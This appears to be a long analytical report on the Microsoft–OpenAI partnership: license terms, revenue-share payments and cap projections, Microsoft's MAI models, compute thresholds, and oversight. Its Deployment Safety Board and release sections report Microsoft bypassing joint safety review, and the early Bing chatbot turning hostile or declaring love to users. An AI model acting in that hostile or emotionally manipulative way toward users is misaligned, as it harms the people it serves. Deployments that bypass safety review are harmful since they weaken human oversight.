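Google, which competes with OpenAI through its Gemini models, was the last of the three largest US cloud companies to agree to offer OpenAI's models. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud*, reported the agreement on 21 October and expected general availability within weeks. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI*, Google started with a private preview that gave selected business customers access to GPT-6 Astra and two cheaper models. There was no known announcement of a wider release by early December.

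On 9 November OpenAI also began selling ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of its chatbot, through AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online store for business software. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise now available in AWS Marketplace*, a company can now buy ChatGPT on its Amazon bill and get new features at the same time as OpenAI's direct customers. A marketplace can sell software hosted elsewhere, so the sale does not mean that ChatGPT runs on AWS.

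OpenAI (2026) reported on 1 December that its models grew faster than any other provider's during their first six months on Bedrock. Fast growth is easier from zero, and the company did not give a sales figure. Fried noted in October that neither Amazon nor OpenAI had given a figure for the extra business. Some of the customers are large, including JPMorgan Chase, which is using OpenAI's cybersecurity models on Bedrock to test its own defenses, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026).

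Without sales figures from Amazon, nobody outside the companies can tell how many of these customers would otherwise have gone to Azure. Some probably used to buy directly from OpenAI, and others may have used Claude.

### Whether anyone else has a license like Microsoft's

No other company is known to have a comparable license. Amazon comes closest. GPT-5.5 runs on Bedrock's own inference engine, so Amazon must have the model's weights on its machines and permission to run them for customers. Before April, the exclusive license would probably have prevented this.

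Permission to host finished models is much narrower than Microsoft's license. OpenAI and Amazon have not announced any rights for Amazon to OpenAI's architecture, fine-tuning code, chip designs or confidential research methods. Amazon might not be able to read the weights it stores, because a developer can encrypt them so that only approved hardware can use them. It is also unclear how long Amazon may run the models, whereas Microsoft has rights through 2032.

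The customized models for Amazon's own products look more like Microsoft's arrangement, since Microsoft also adapts OpenAI's models for products such as Copilot. OpenAI announced in February that Amazon's teams would be able to "tailor" the models, but it confirmed Microsoft's exclusive license the same day, so the companies apparently did not regard this customization as a competing license. OpenAI could let Amazon adjust a model through an interface without giving it the weights.

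Google also plans to offer OpenAI's models inside its own products, including Antigravity, its software for programmers. Microsoft does something similar in GitHub Copilot. Google could do this by paying for each request, without a broader license, and neither Google nor OpenAI has described one.

In August 2025, while Microsoft's license was still exclusive, OpenAI released the weights of two smaller models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under Apache 2.0. This standard open-source license lets anyone copy, change and sell the models, and it has no end date. Either Microsoft's contract left room for such releases or Microsoft agreed to this one. Google Cloud's *OpenAI models* lists both models and describes the larger one as nearly equal to OpenAI's o4-mini on core reasoning tests. The public has broader rights to these two models than Microsoft is known to have to the rest, but both are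 far less capable than Astra.

OpenAI has little reason to give another cloud company the rights it gave Microsoft. It granted those rights when it needed billions of dollars and had few other ways to raise the money. It can now earn money from Amazon's and Google's customers by selling access to its models, without teaching either company how to build them.

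## What each company pays

Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of what it earns from selling OpenAI's models. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a reported 20 percent of its revenue through 2030, unless the payments first reach a cap, reportedly $38 billion. The companies have not announced a price for the license, and outsiders cannot work one out because Microsoft acquired it together with shares in OpenAI and large sales of cloud services.

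### Payments in both directions

Before April 2026, each company paid the other a share of its revenue from selling OpenAI's technology. If a business bought a GPT model through Azure, Microsoft owed OpenAI part of the money. If it bought from OpenAI, OpenAI owed Microsoft a share, which Ars Technica and PitchBook both put at 20 percent, or $200 on a $1,000 purchase.

Less is known about Microsoft's payments. PPC Land's *Microsoft and OpenAI rewrite the deal* traces them to the original commercial arrangement, but the companies have not published the rate or a list of the sales that counted. Sales of model access on Azure would be simple to include, but Copilot subscriptions are harder because customers are also paying for Microsoft's own software.

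The table follows the $1,000 through each route, using the reported 20 percent.

| Where the business buys | Before April 2026 | Now | After the cap or the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from OpenAI | OpenAI owes Microsoft $200 | OpenAI owes Microsoft $200 | Neither owes the other a share |
| From Microsoft, on Azure | Microsoft owes OpenAI an undisclosed share | Microsoft owes nothing | Microsoft owes nothing |
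| From Amazon | Not available | OpenAI probably owes Microsoft 20 percent of what Amazon passes on | Neither owes the other a share |

The April change gave the two companies opposite preferences about where customers buy OpenAI's models. Under the published terms, OpenAI earns nothing directly when a business buys one on Azure, so it should prefer to sell the model itself or through Amazon. Microsoft keeps all the revenue from an Azure sale and pays only the cost of running the model.

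The companies had already agreed in October 2025 that OpenAI would make its revenue share payments "over a longer period of time" (OpenAI). They did not publish the new schedule, but OpenAI could pay some of what it owes for sales through 2030 after that year.

### Whether the license is royalty-free

Microsoft's two most senior executives call the license royalty-free. A royalty is a payment to the owner of a technology that rises with how much the licensee uses or sells it. On an earnings call two days after the April announcement, Nadella told investors, "We have a frontier model, royalty free, with all the IP rights," and said this access would last until 2032, according to Microsoft's transcript (2026). Chief financial officer Amy Hood advised them to think of the intellectual property "as royalty free with the elimination of our rev share" to OpenAI.

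Hood's explanation suggests that the revenue share had worked as a royalty, and that the license became royalty-free because Microsoft stopped paying it. This fits the announced terms. OpenAI did not use the phrase "royalty-free" in April, and Hood was telling analysts how to model Microsoft's finances, not quoting the contract. But Hood and Nadella could not lawfully mislead investors about a cost of this size, so Microsoft very likely owes OpenAI no payments that rise with its use of the models.

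A royalty-free license can have a fixed fee, though none has been reported here. Microsoft still has to buy chips and electricity to run the models, and these costs grow with every request. Earlier on the same call, Hood said that intellectual property from Microsoft's partnerships was "obviously free to us for a long time" and helped its profit margins. Even so, the gross margin of Microsoft's cloud business fell to 66 percent in the year to June 2026, which Microsoft attributed to spending on AI infrastructure and growing use of AI products.

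Under the terms announced so far, the revenue share ends two years before the license, so Microsoft can keep using OpenAI's models in 2031 and 2032 while neither company pays the other a percentage of sales. PitchBook considers the lack of published terms after 2030 a major risk for OpenAI's investors. The companies might negotiate new payments, but nothing they have announced requires OpenAI to accept any.

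### When OpenAI would reach the cap

The $38 billion figure comes from press reports. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* credits it to The Information. Outlook Business' *OpenAI and Microsoft have capped total revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion* and PitchBook give the same number, but they may be repeating the same report, so their agreement adds little evidence.

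If the reported 20 percent share and $38 billion cap are both right, OpenAI will reach the cap when the revenue subject to the share totals $190 billion. The year depends on how fast that revenue grows.

The table shows one possible revenue path, based on PitchBook's June 2026 analysis. The analysis gives OpenAI's 2026 revenue target as about $30 billion, projects roughly $62 billion for 2028, and estimates that current data support $90 billion to $120 billion for 2030. The table uses the midpoint of the 2030 range, and its figures for 2027 and 2029 are halfway between those for the years on either side. It starts counting in January 2026.

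| Year | OpenAI's revenue | Total so far | 20 percent of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $30 billion | $30 billion | $6.0 billion |
| 2027 | $46 billion | $76 billion | $15.2 billion |
| 2028 | $62 billion | $138 billion | $27.6 billion |
| 2029 | $83.5 billion | $221.5 billion | $44.3 billion, above the cap |
| 2030 | $105 billion | $326.5 billion | $65.3 billion, above the cap |

On this path OpenAI reaches the cap around August 2029.

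The companies have not announced the date from which the cap counts, and it isn't clear from press reports. PitchBook's chart of the payments begins in 2025, but its analyst may just have chosen to start there. The date makes little difference, because OpenAI's revenue was much smaller in earlier years than it is expected to be in 2029. If the count includes the $13.1 billion of revenue from 2025, it reaches the cap in June 2029. If it begins in April 2026, and so also leaves out the first quarter's $5.7 billion, it reaches the cap in September 2029.

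PitchBook expects OpenAI to reach the cap around 2028, which is too early to fit its own $62 billion projection. It seems to have used a second, much steeper set of numbers. PitchBook calculates that without a cap, OpenAI's own projections would have led to payments of $108 billion to $135 billion through 2030. At 20 percent, those payments imply total revenue of $540 billion to $675 billion. Even if revenue grew steadily from $30 billion in 2026 to produce the higher total, OpenAI would not reach the cap until around the start of 2029.

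The choice of path has a much larger effect on OpenAI's savings. PitchBook estimates savings of $70 billion to $97 billion, and Business Chief reports the upper figure. On the slower path in the table, OpenAI would save about $27 billion ($65.3 billion minus $38 billion). All these estimates assume that the old payments would have continued through 2030, although an AGI declaration could have ended them sooner.

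Microsoft is not guaranteed the full $38 billion at which OpenAI's payments are capped. For the payments to reach that cap, OpenAI's revenue would have to average $38 billion a year from 2026 to 2030. If revenue stayed at its first-quarter 2026 pace of about $22.8 billion a year, Microsoft would receive only about $22.8 billion over the five years. OpenAI's payments rise and fall with its sales until they reach the cap, although Business Chief describes the cap as turning a variable cost into a fixed one.

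It is also unclear which revenue counts. OpenAI began selling advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 and, according to PitchBook, projects $100 billion a year from them by 2030. The companies first wrote the contract when OpenAI had little to sell, so it may not deal clearly with advertising. If advertising did not count, OpenAI would pay less each year and take longer to reach the cap.

The cap matters to OpenAI because its margins are thin. PitchBook estimates that OpenAI spends 67 cents of every dollar it takes in on computing. If another 20 cents goes to Microsoft, 13 cents is left for research, staff and everything else. Once OpenAI reaches the cap, it would have 33 cents left if computing still took 67 cents.

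PitchBook estimates that OpenAI's revenue share cost it only about 5 percent of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and attributes the low figure to the cap. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the announced terms, because the companies agreed to the cap in April, after the quarter had ended, and kept the percentage the same. A cap on total payments would not normally reduce the rate before OpenAI reached the cap. The longer payment schedule the companies agreed to in October might explain a low cash payment, but OpenAI would still owe the rest.

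### The October 2025 exchange

Microsoft extended its license to 2032 as part of a much larger deal. It gave up its right of first refusal and agreed to OpenAI's recapitalization, which left Microsoft with a stake of about 27 percent, then valued at $135 billion. OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

Microsoft had been funding OpenAI since 2019 in return for an interest in its for-profit arm, and the recapitalization turned that interest into ordinary shares valued at $135 billion. The shares were not a payment for the license. Their valuation implied that all of OpenAI was worth $500 billion. Microsoft has since reported that its stake fell to about 25 percent as OpenAI raised more money. At the $852 billion valuation that PitchBook used in June 2026, a 25 percent stake would be worth about $213 billion.

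OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to buy computing power from Microsoft is not the price of the license either. Microsoft has to build and run the data centers that supply the computing power, so it gains only the profit on those sales. The companies have not published the prices, the profit margin or the number of years over which OpenAI will buy the services. OpenAI might also have bought much of this computing power from Microsoft without a license agreement.

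Microsoft committed $13 billion to OpenAI and received shares and a license. Nobody outside the negotiations can work out the license's price, because they don't know what the shares would have been worth without the license when Microsoft agreed to each investment. The shares' October 2025 value can't be used instead, since it would give the license a price of minus $122 billion. If the shares alone were worth $8 billion at the time of the investments, Microsoft in effect paid $5 billion for the license and its other rights. If they were worth $13 billion, it paid nothing extra.

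Microsoft's accounts do not show a price for the license. A company that buys a license separately would normally record it as an intangible asset, an asset with no physical form. Microsoft acquired $804 million of intangible assets from all sources in the year to June 2026, so it did not record a price of billions of dollars for the October extension. It may still have given substantial value for the extension by agreeing to the recapitalization and giving up other rights.

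The individual terms of the April 2026 amendment are also hard to price, because the companies again traded several things at once. To put a price on exclusivity, an outsider would need to know how much Microsoft had been paying OpenAI and how likely the companies thought it was that AGI would arrive before 2030.

An analyst could instead estimate what the license is worth to Microsoft, for example by calculating what Copilot's use of the models would cost at OpenAI's public prices. This would require usage figures for Copilot, and the estimate could differ greatly from what Microsoft pays for the license.

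### What Microsoft earns from OpenAI

OpenAI has become one of Microsoft's largest sources of revenue. It accounted for $24.1 billion, or about 7 percent, of Microsoft's $331.8 billion in revenue in the year to June 2026. Microsoft discloses the amount in its annual report because its stake in OpenAI makes OpenAI a "related party", and accounting rules require companies to report dealings with related parties.

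Bishop reported $10 billion for the following quarter, about two-thirds more than the previous year's quarterly average. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results put that quarter's total revenue at $92.3 billion, which is consistent with the 11 percent share Bishop reported. Microsoft earned more from OpenAI than from any one of Xbox, search and advertising, or Windows licenses for PCs and Surface devices.

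Both totals combine OpenAI's payments for Azure services with its revenue share. The annual report describes the $24.1 billion as "inclusive of revenue-sharing payments" but does not give a separate figure for them.

By a rough estimate, Azure services make up most of the total. OpenAI's revenue was $13.1 billion in 2025 and reached an annual rate of $22.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its revenue in Microsoft's financial year, which runs from July 2025 through June 2026, was probably between those figures. At 20 percent, Microsoft's share would be between $2.6 billion and $4.6 billion, leaving roughly $20 billion for Azure and anything else OpenAI bought. This assumes that Microsoft records its share when OpenAI makes a sale. If Microsoft records some of its share later, the Azure portion would be larger.

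At the end of June 2026, OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6 billion of this money. That is about a quarter of the year's total, which would be normal for a fast-growing customer that takes a few months to pay its bills. The $6 billion might also include revenue share that the October agreement lets OpenAI pay more slowly.

Neither total includes what Microsoft earns from the license. When a company subscribes to Copilot or pays to use a GPT model on Azure, the money comes from that company, not from OpenAI, so Microsoft records it elsewhere. If OpenAI stopped using Azure, most of the $24.1 billion would disappear, but Microsoft could still sell Copilot under its license.

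Microsoft also keeps changes in the accounting value of its OpenAI stake separate from revenue. In the year to June 2026, it recorded $6.5 billion of net gains on its investments in OpenAI, after $4.8 billion of net losses the year before. The gain came mainly from the recapitalization and was not cash from OpenAI. The stake's accounting value is far below its market value. In June 2026, Microsoft carried all its equity-method investments, including its OpenAI stake, at a total of $12 billion.

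The 70 percent figure reported in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) is an estimate based on Microsoft's filings. In April, Nadella told investors that the company's AI business had passed $37 billion in annual revenue at its current pace. OpenAI's $24.1 billion is about 65 percent of that, close to the estimate. But the $24.1 billion is a full year's sales, while the $37 billion is a quarter's pace projected over a year, and Microsoft has not explained which sales it counts as AI. The true proportion could be well above or below 70 percent, though it is clearly large.

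That dependence exposes Microsoft to OpenAI's finances. OpenAI lost nearly $7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to PitchBook, so it needs investors' money to pay some of its bills. Microsoft is no longer the main source of that money. By June 2026, Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion of its $13 billion commitment, less than half the revenue it received from OpenAI in that financial year. Its income from OpenAI now depends partly on whether other investors, including its competitor Amazon, keep funding the company.

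## How Microsoft uses the license

Microsoft uses its license to run OpenAI's models in its own data centers, build them into products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, and sell access to other businesses. Any company can put an OpenAI model into a product without a special license by paying for API access, and Microsoft pays OpenAI's rival Anthropic for Claude models. The license matters most when Microsoft runs a model itself, changes it or resells it.

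### From OpenAI's release to Microsoft's products

Microsoft began offering GPT-6 Astra on Azure on 3 September 2026, at first only to customers in a limited access program, as Sweetman and Moneypenny announced. GitHub added it to GitHub Copilot a day later (GitHub, 2026). On 22 September Microsoft announced two more models from the same family on Azure (Moneypenny, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra, Sol, and Luna for production AI agents in Microsoft Foundry*). On 20 November Microsoft began rolling out newer versions, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, to Microsoft Copilot (Microsoft, 2026, *Available today*).

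When a manager asks Copilot in Word to turn a folder of meeting notes into a report, Copilot finds the notes and sends the relevant passages to a model along with the request. The model writes a draft, and Copilot puts it into the document. Everything except the model is Microsoft's own software, and a competitor could write something similar around OpenAI's API.

| Step | Does Microsoft need its license? | Could an ordinary API customer do it? |
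|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights to Azure and run the model there | Yes | No |
| Build the model into Copilot or GitHub Copilot | Only if Microsoft runs the model itself | Yes, by paying for each request |
| Sell businesses direct access to the model | Yes | No. OpenAI's standard terms bar customers from reselling access |
| Fine-tune the model | Yes, to do it on its own machines | Only where OpenAI offers fine-tuning as a service |
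| Rewrite the serving software or move the model to different chips | Yes | No |

Microsoft is sometimes both a licensee and a customer for the same model. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 became the preferred model in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft would serve it "natively" and also access it through OpenAI's API, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6 is now the preferred model in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). The companies did not explain why Microsoft would buy access to a model it could run itself. Microsoft may have been short of computing power, or OpenAI's API may have had features that Azure's version lacked.

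Microsoft presumably pays for those API requests, even though its executives call the license royalty-free. If OpenAI's reported 20 percent revenue share covers these sales, Microsoft would get back $20 of every $100 it spent. The companies have not disclosed the price or whether the revenue share applies.

The license also affects how much Microsoft earns from a customer's choice of model. GitHub bills Astra at "provider list pricing", so programmers pay OpenAI's standard rate. Suppose a task costs the programmer $1 and the computing costs Microsoft 40 cents. If Microsoft runs its own copy of Astra, it keeps 60 cents. If the programmer picks a Claude model at the same price, Microsoft pays Anthropic out of that dollar and may keep very little.

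### Tuning, serving software and chips

Because Microsoft holds the weights, it can make its own versions of OpenAI's models. In late 2025, Microsoft's GitHub added to Copilot a coding model called Raptor mini, which it had made by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. An API customer could do this only if OpenAI offered fine-tuning for that model, and OpenAI would keep the new weights.

Microsoft can also make the models cheaper to run. Nadella told investors in October 2025 that Microsoft had increased the output per chip of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 by more than 30 percent. With a 30 percent increase, the same chips can handle 130 requests in the time they used to handle 100, so each request costs about 23 percent less. A customer using OpenAI's API would benefit only if OpenAI cut its prices.

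The same rights let Microsoft run the models on hardware it chooses. When Microsoft announced its Maia 200 chip in January 2026, it planned to use the chip to run OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models. Engineers have to adapt a model's inference code to a new type of chip, which they cannot do with only API access.

Microsoft has made less visible use of OpenAI's chip designs. Nadella said in November 2025 that Microsoft had full access to them, but the company is not known to have put an OpenAI-designed chip into service. Its Maia 200 chip came out only two months after his remarks, and chips take years to design, so it probably drew little on OpenAI's work. That work could have more influence on a later generation.

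### The old limits on Microsoft's own models

Before October 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred Microsoft from doing its own AGI research and capped the size of the models it could train, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*. Mustafa Suleyman, head of the Microsoft AI division, told them, "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation."

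The cap probably limited the total calculations used in training, although Goldman and Kahn describe it as a number of calculations per second. A limit on speed alone would have let Microsoft train a model of any size by taking longer. Ten thousand chips running for 100 days do about the same work as 100,000 chips running for 10 days.

TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes a narrower ban, on developing AGI with OpenAI's research. The broader account is more likely to be right. Suleyman ran the division bound by the limit and complained about its effect on Microsoft's work in general. The broader account also fits the October 2025 announcement, which presented Microsoft's freedom to pursue AGI as new. The contract may have contained both restrictions.

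### The compute thresholds

Since October 2025, the rules for Microsoft's AGI development have depended on whether it uses OpenAI's IP. The companies have announced no size limit for AGI that Microsoft builds without that IP, either alone or with another partner. If Microsoft uses the IP to develop AGI before AGI is declared, the models are "subject to compute thresholds". The companies gave no numbers for these thresholds but described them as "significantly larger" than the systems used to train leading models at the time.

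It is unclear whether Microsoft would have to stop when it reaches a threshold or could train larger models with OpenAI's permission. The public terms also don't define "uses." Training a model on GPT-6's answers would almost certainly count, but it is less clear whether a model would count if the engineer who designed it had read OpenAI's code and remembered what worked.

The thresholds may still apply after the April 2026 amendment, since OpenAI and Microsoft did not mention them when they announced it, but nobody outside the companies is known to have confirmed this either way. The thresholds were to last only until OpenAI declared AGI. If the contract no longer provides for a declaration, as Brockman's remark in September suggests, the companies must have dropped the thresholds, set a different end date, or left Microsoft with a limit that has no obvious end.

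### Microsoft's models since June 2026

Suleyman announced a new superintelligence team on 6 November 2025, nine days after the companies published the October terms. He described the arrangement to Goldman and Kahn as "a best-of-both environment", in which Microsoft could build its own frontier models and still work closely with OpenAI. He expected Microsoft to take several years to get fully on that path.

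The first large release came seven months later, in June 2026, when Microsoft announced seven models for reasoning, coding, images, speech and transcription under the name MAI, for Microsoft AI. The flagship, MAI-Thinking-1, was a medium-sized reasoning model. According to *Building a hill-climbing machine* (Suleyman, 2026), people preferred its answers to those of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in blind comparisons. Sonnet was Anthropic's middle range, so this was a good result for a first attempt but did not put Microsoft level with the best models.

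MAI-Base-2, announced on 15 October, is far more ambitious. It is a base model, produced by the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 80 billion at a time. *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Microsoft trained it on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days in August and September. When announced, it was still in post-training, the stage that turns a base model into something people can use, and Microsoft gave no release date.

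Suleyman told staff the same day that MAI-Base-2 was better than the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and had needed a quarter of the computing power to train. 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's report, says that Microsoft compared the two privately on how well they predict patterns in information. Microsoft has not published the results. A better base model does not guarantee a better product, because much of a finished model's ability comes from post-training. By then, GPT-5.6 was no longer OpenAI's best model, since Astra had been on sale for six weeks.

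Microsoft released seven more models on 17 November, competing mostly on price. According to Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), MAI-Code-2 reaches 98 percent of GPT-6.1 Sol's coding quality at about 40 percent of the price. Microsoft made these comparisons itself, and three days after the release it began putting a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Sol, into Copilot.

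### Whether Microsoft's models draw on OpenAI IP

Microsoft presents the MAI models as its own work. Suleyman wrote in June that "every component of the system, from architecture to training pipeline to post-training" came from Microsoft. He also ruled out distillation from other laboratories' models, meaning training on their outputs. If he is right, the compute thresholds do not apply to these models, and Microsoft can keep using them after its OpenAI license ends.

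The published account of MAI-Thinking-1's training is consistent with this. *Microsoft strikes out on its own*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that Microsoft trained a base model on 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and then on another 3.55 trillion, mostly written by people. Microsoft then trained several specialist copies and distilled them into one model, so the teachers were its own models. In its technical report, Microsoft AI (2026) adds that the model learned to reason by trial and feedback, without first seeing examples of reasoning.

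One component seems to have come from OpenAI. Labindex's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a third-party summary, reports that the model uses OpenAI's o200k_base tokenizer, which splits text into tokens before the model processes it. If so, the claim about "every component" is slightly too strong. But OpenAI has published that tokenizer under an open-source license, so Microsoft could use it without any special agreement.

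Suleyman told staff that the comparison between MAI-Base-2 and GPT-5.6 drew on technical information Microsoft had about OpenAI's models. Customers cannot normally measure how well GPT-5.6's base model predicts text, because OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 as a finished product, but Microsoft's license may have given it the weights or OpenAI's internal results. If Microsoft's engineers used the comparison to decide what to improve, OpenAI could argue that its IP had helped to develop MAI-Base-2. Microsoft could reply that comparing its model with a competitor's is not copying.

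The answer probably made no practical difference for MAI-Base-2, because its training run seems to have fallen well below the thresholds, which were significantly higher than the leading systems of October 2025. Microsoft's 16,000 GB200 chips do roughly the work of 40,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, or 80,000 if Microsoft counted each pair of processors as one chip. By 2025, Musk's company xAI had a training cluster with more than 100,000 H100s. Suleyman has promised a rapid increase in computing power, however, so a later model might reach the thresholds.

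Microsoft based Decision-1.1, a small model that helps software sort requests and choose between options, on Google's freely available Gemma 4, according to *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 2026). The model does not carry the MAI name.

### How much Microsoft still depends on OpenAI

Microsoft now chooses among its own models, OpenAI's and other companies' according to the task. In the middle tier of GitHub's automatic code review, for example, three copies of GPT-6.1 Sol look for bugs and GPT-6 Astra checks what they find. The most expensive tier adds two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes*. Programmers can also pick a model, and in September the options included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 (GitHub, 2026). Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was added in August.

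Microsoft has also started replacing its suppliers' models in simpler features. *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reported in early July 2026 that Microsoft was moving some functions from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to its own MAI models. *Microsoft replaces OpenAI, Anthropic models with its own AI in Excel, Outlook* (Sunil, 2026) reported that the aim was to cut costs and that GitHub Copilot was also affected. Microsoft used its own models where they were good enough but kept OpenAI's where quality mattered more, and GPT-5.6 became the preferred model in Microsoft 365 Copilot that same week.

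Microsoft pays no royalty on the OpenAI models it runs itself, so replacing one with a model of its own saves money only if the new model needs less computing. Suleyman reports such savings from an MAI model tuned for Excel, which he says matches GPT-5.4 and is up to ten times as efficient. Ehsan argues that whenever Microsoft's own model answers a Copilot request, Microsoft keeps a margin it would otherwise pay a partner. This is true when the model replaces Claude, but not when it replaces an OpenAI model that Microsoft runs itself.

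Anthropic is therefore the supplier Microsoft has the clearest financial reason to replace. Suleyman wants Microsoft to stop paying it, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI chief says the company wants to “eliminate” what it pays Anthropic*. Microsoft also agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of Azure services. Claude gives Microsoft a strong alternative if an OpenAI model disappoints, and Microsoft would lose it by dropping Claude before its own models were as good.

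If OpenAI stopped releasing models tomorrow, Copilot would keep working, because Microsoft would still have the current models under its license and could use Claude for difficult tasks and MAI models for routine ones. This is a much stronger position than in November 2023, when Microsoft was prepared to hire most of OpenAI's staff. But Microsoft has not yet released a model of its own that matches OpenAI's best, so its products would cost more to run or gradually fall behind. Suleyman said in eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO* that Microsoft had to be "truly self-sufficient in AI". It has not reached that goal, and the first real test of its progress will be how well MAI-Base-2 performs after post-training.

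Microsoft depends on OpenAI more as a customer than as a supplier of models. OpenAI's payments make up most of Microsoft's AI revenue by some estimates, and no in-house model can replace that revenue.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI created a joint Deployment Safety Board to deal with the risk that one company might release a model they share before the other thinks it is safe. OpenAI said in 2023 that the board approves decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain level of capability, such as GPT-4. On that description, neither company could release a powerful OpenAI model on its own.

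The board's known record is short and not very reassuring. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that Bing had run a small test with an early version of the model, which the board had not reviewed beforehand. Microsoft said the board approved it afterward.

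The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Altman told OpenAI's directors the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. The Journal also reported that Altman told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from review, but the company's top lawyer denied exempting it. These accounts concern Altman's firing, so some of the people involved had reasons to make him look bad. Microsoft had no such reason when it confirmed the test in India, and its confirmation is the strongest evidence that a company could bypass the board.

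The companies did not mention the board when they announced the October 2025 agreement or the April 2026 amendment. The board may still review every major model, or the companies may have replaced it with separate reviews.

### "Appropriate safety guardrails"

Microsoft's rights to models that OpenAI builds after AGI come "with appropriate safety guardrails", a phrase that OpenAI and Microsoft have not defined. Guardrails could be filters that stop a model from answering dangerous requests, security rules for storing the weights, limits on who may use the model, or a requirement for outside testing before release. Some of these would restrict Microsoft much more than others. Microsoft already filters requests on Azure, but a rule that only approved customers could use a model might keep that model out of Copilot.

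The public wording does not specify who decides which guardrails are appropriate. If OpenAI decides, it could delay Microsoft's use of its most valuable models by asking for stricter guardrails. If Microsoft decides, the requirement adds little to what a careful company would do anyway. A joint board or an outside expert could also decide, but the companies have not announced either arrangement.

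It is also unclear what happens if Microsoft's guardrails are inadequate. The reference to guardrails appears in the sentence that grants the rights, so OpenAI could argue that Microsoft has no right to a post-AGI model without adequate guardrails. If that is correct, OpenAI might be able to stop Microsoft from running the model. Microsoft could argue that it has the right regardless and only has a duty to use the model safely, in which case OpenAI might only be able to claim damages.

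### Who decides on a release

Microsoft released OpenAI's GPT-4 before OpenAI did. It launched a chatbot in Bing on 7 February 2023 and confirmed five weeks later, when OpenAI announced GPT-4, that the chatbot had been running on that model all along. In long conversations with some early users, the chatbot became hostile or declared its love for them. Because Microsoft ran the product, it could respond at once by limiting the length of conversations.

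Today OpenAI decides when to release a model in its own products, and Microsoft decides whether and how to offer it in Copilot and on Azure, as it did with its limited access program for Astra. The companies have not announced that either can veto the other's releases, apart from whatever power the Deployment Safety Board still has. They also have not said whether Microsoft could release a finished model that OpenAI was holding back. Microsoft has had rights to internal-only models, but those rights may cover studying the models and not selling them.

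If OpenAI discovered that one of its models gives reliable instructions for making a biological weapon, it could switch the model off for its own API customers within minutes, but it could not switch off a copy running on Microsoft's machines. Microsoft would have strong reasons to cooperate in such a clear case. It might act more slowly on a less obvious risk if thousands of businesses relied on the model, and OpenAI could then require Microsoft to withdraw it only if the contract gave OpenAI that right.

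## Challenges in court and from competition authorities

No court or competition authority is known to have changed Microsoft's license. Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's origins as a charity failed in May 2026 because he sued too late. The UK's competition authority decided in March 2025 that it had no power to review the partnership. Neither the jury nor the regulator had to decide whether the license was proper.

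### Musk's claim that the technology belonged to a charity

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He argued that these donations had created a charitable trust, which would have obliged OpenAI to use them only for an agreed public purpose. The founders had agreed that the nonprofit would own whatever OpenAI developed and use it "for the good of the world". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted those words in the January 2026 ruling that sent the case to trial (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

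In 2019 OpenAI created its for-profit arm, then moved all its employees there along with "substantially all" of the intellectual property the nonprofit had developed. Microsoft invested in that arm in July 2019 and received its first license. Musk could therefore argue that donors had paid for technology that a commercial partner was now entitled to sell.

The ruling confirms the earlier report that the 2019 contract gave Microsoft an exclusive license to one model for one year. OpenAI could not open-source the model during that time, although its founders had planned to try to open-source their technology. The ruling also establishes that Microsoft's commercial rights grew in 2021 as well as in 2023.

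If OpenAI had moved the technology in breach of a charitable trust, Microsoft's rights to it might have been open to challenge, because a company can license only what it has the right to license. But trust law generally protects a buyer who pays without knowing about the breach, so the challenge depended heavily on what Microsoft knew. The argument was also strongest for technology that existed in 2019. OpenAI built its later models in the for-profit arm, largely with investors' money, and Musk would have had to show that the charity still had a claim to them.

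### What Microsoft knew about the donors

Musk accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting OpenAI's breach of its duties, so he had to prove that Microsoft knew of the breach. One of his best pieces of evidence was an email from March 2018, when Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture in AI hardware. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether "the big OpenAI donors" knew about the plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

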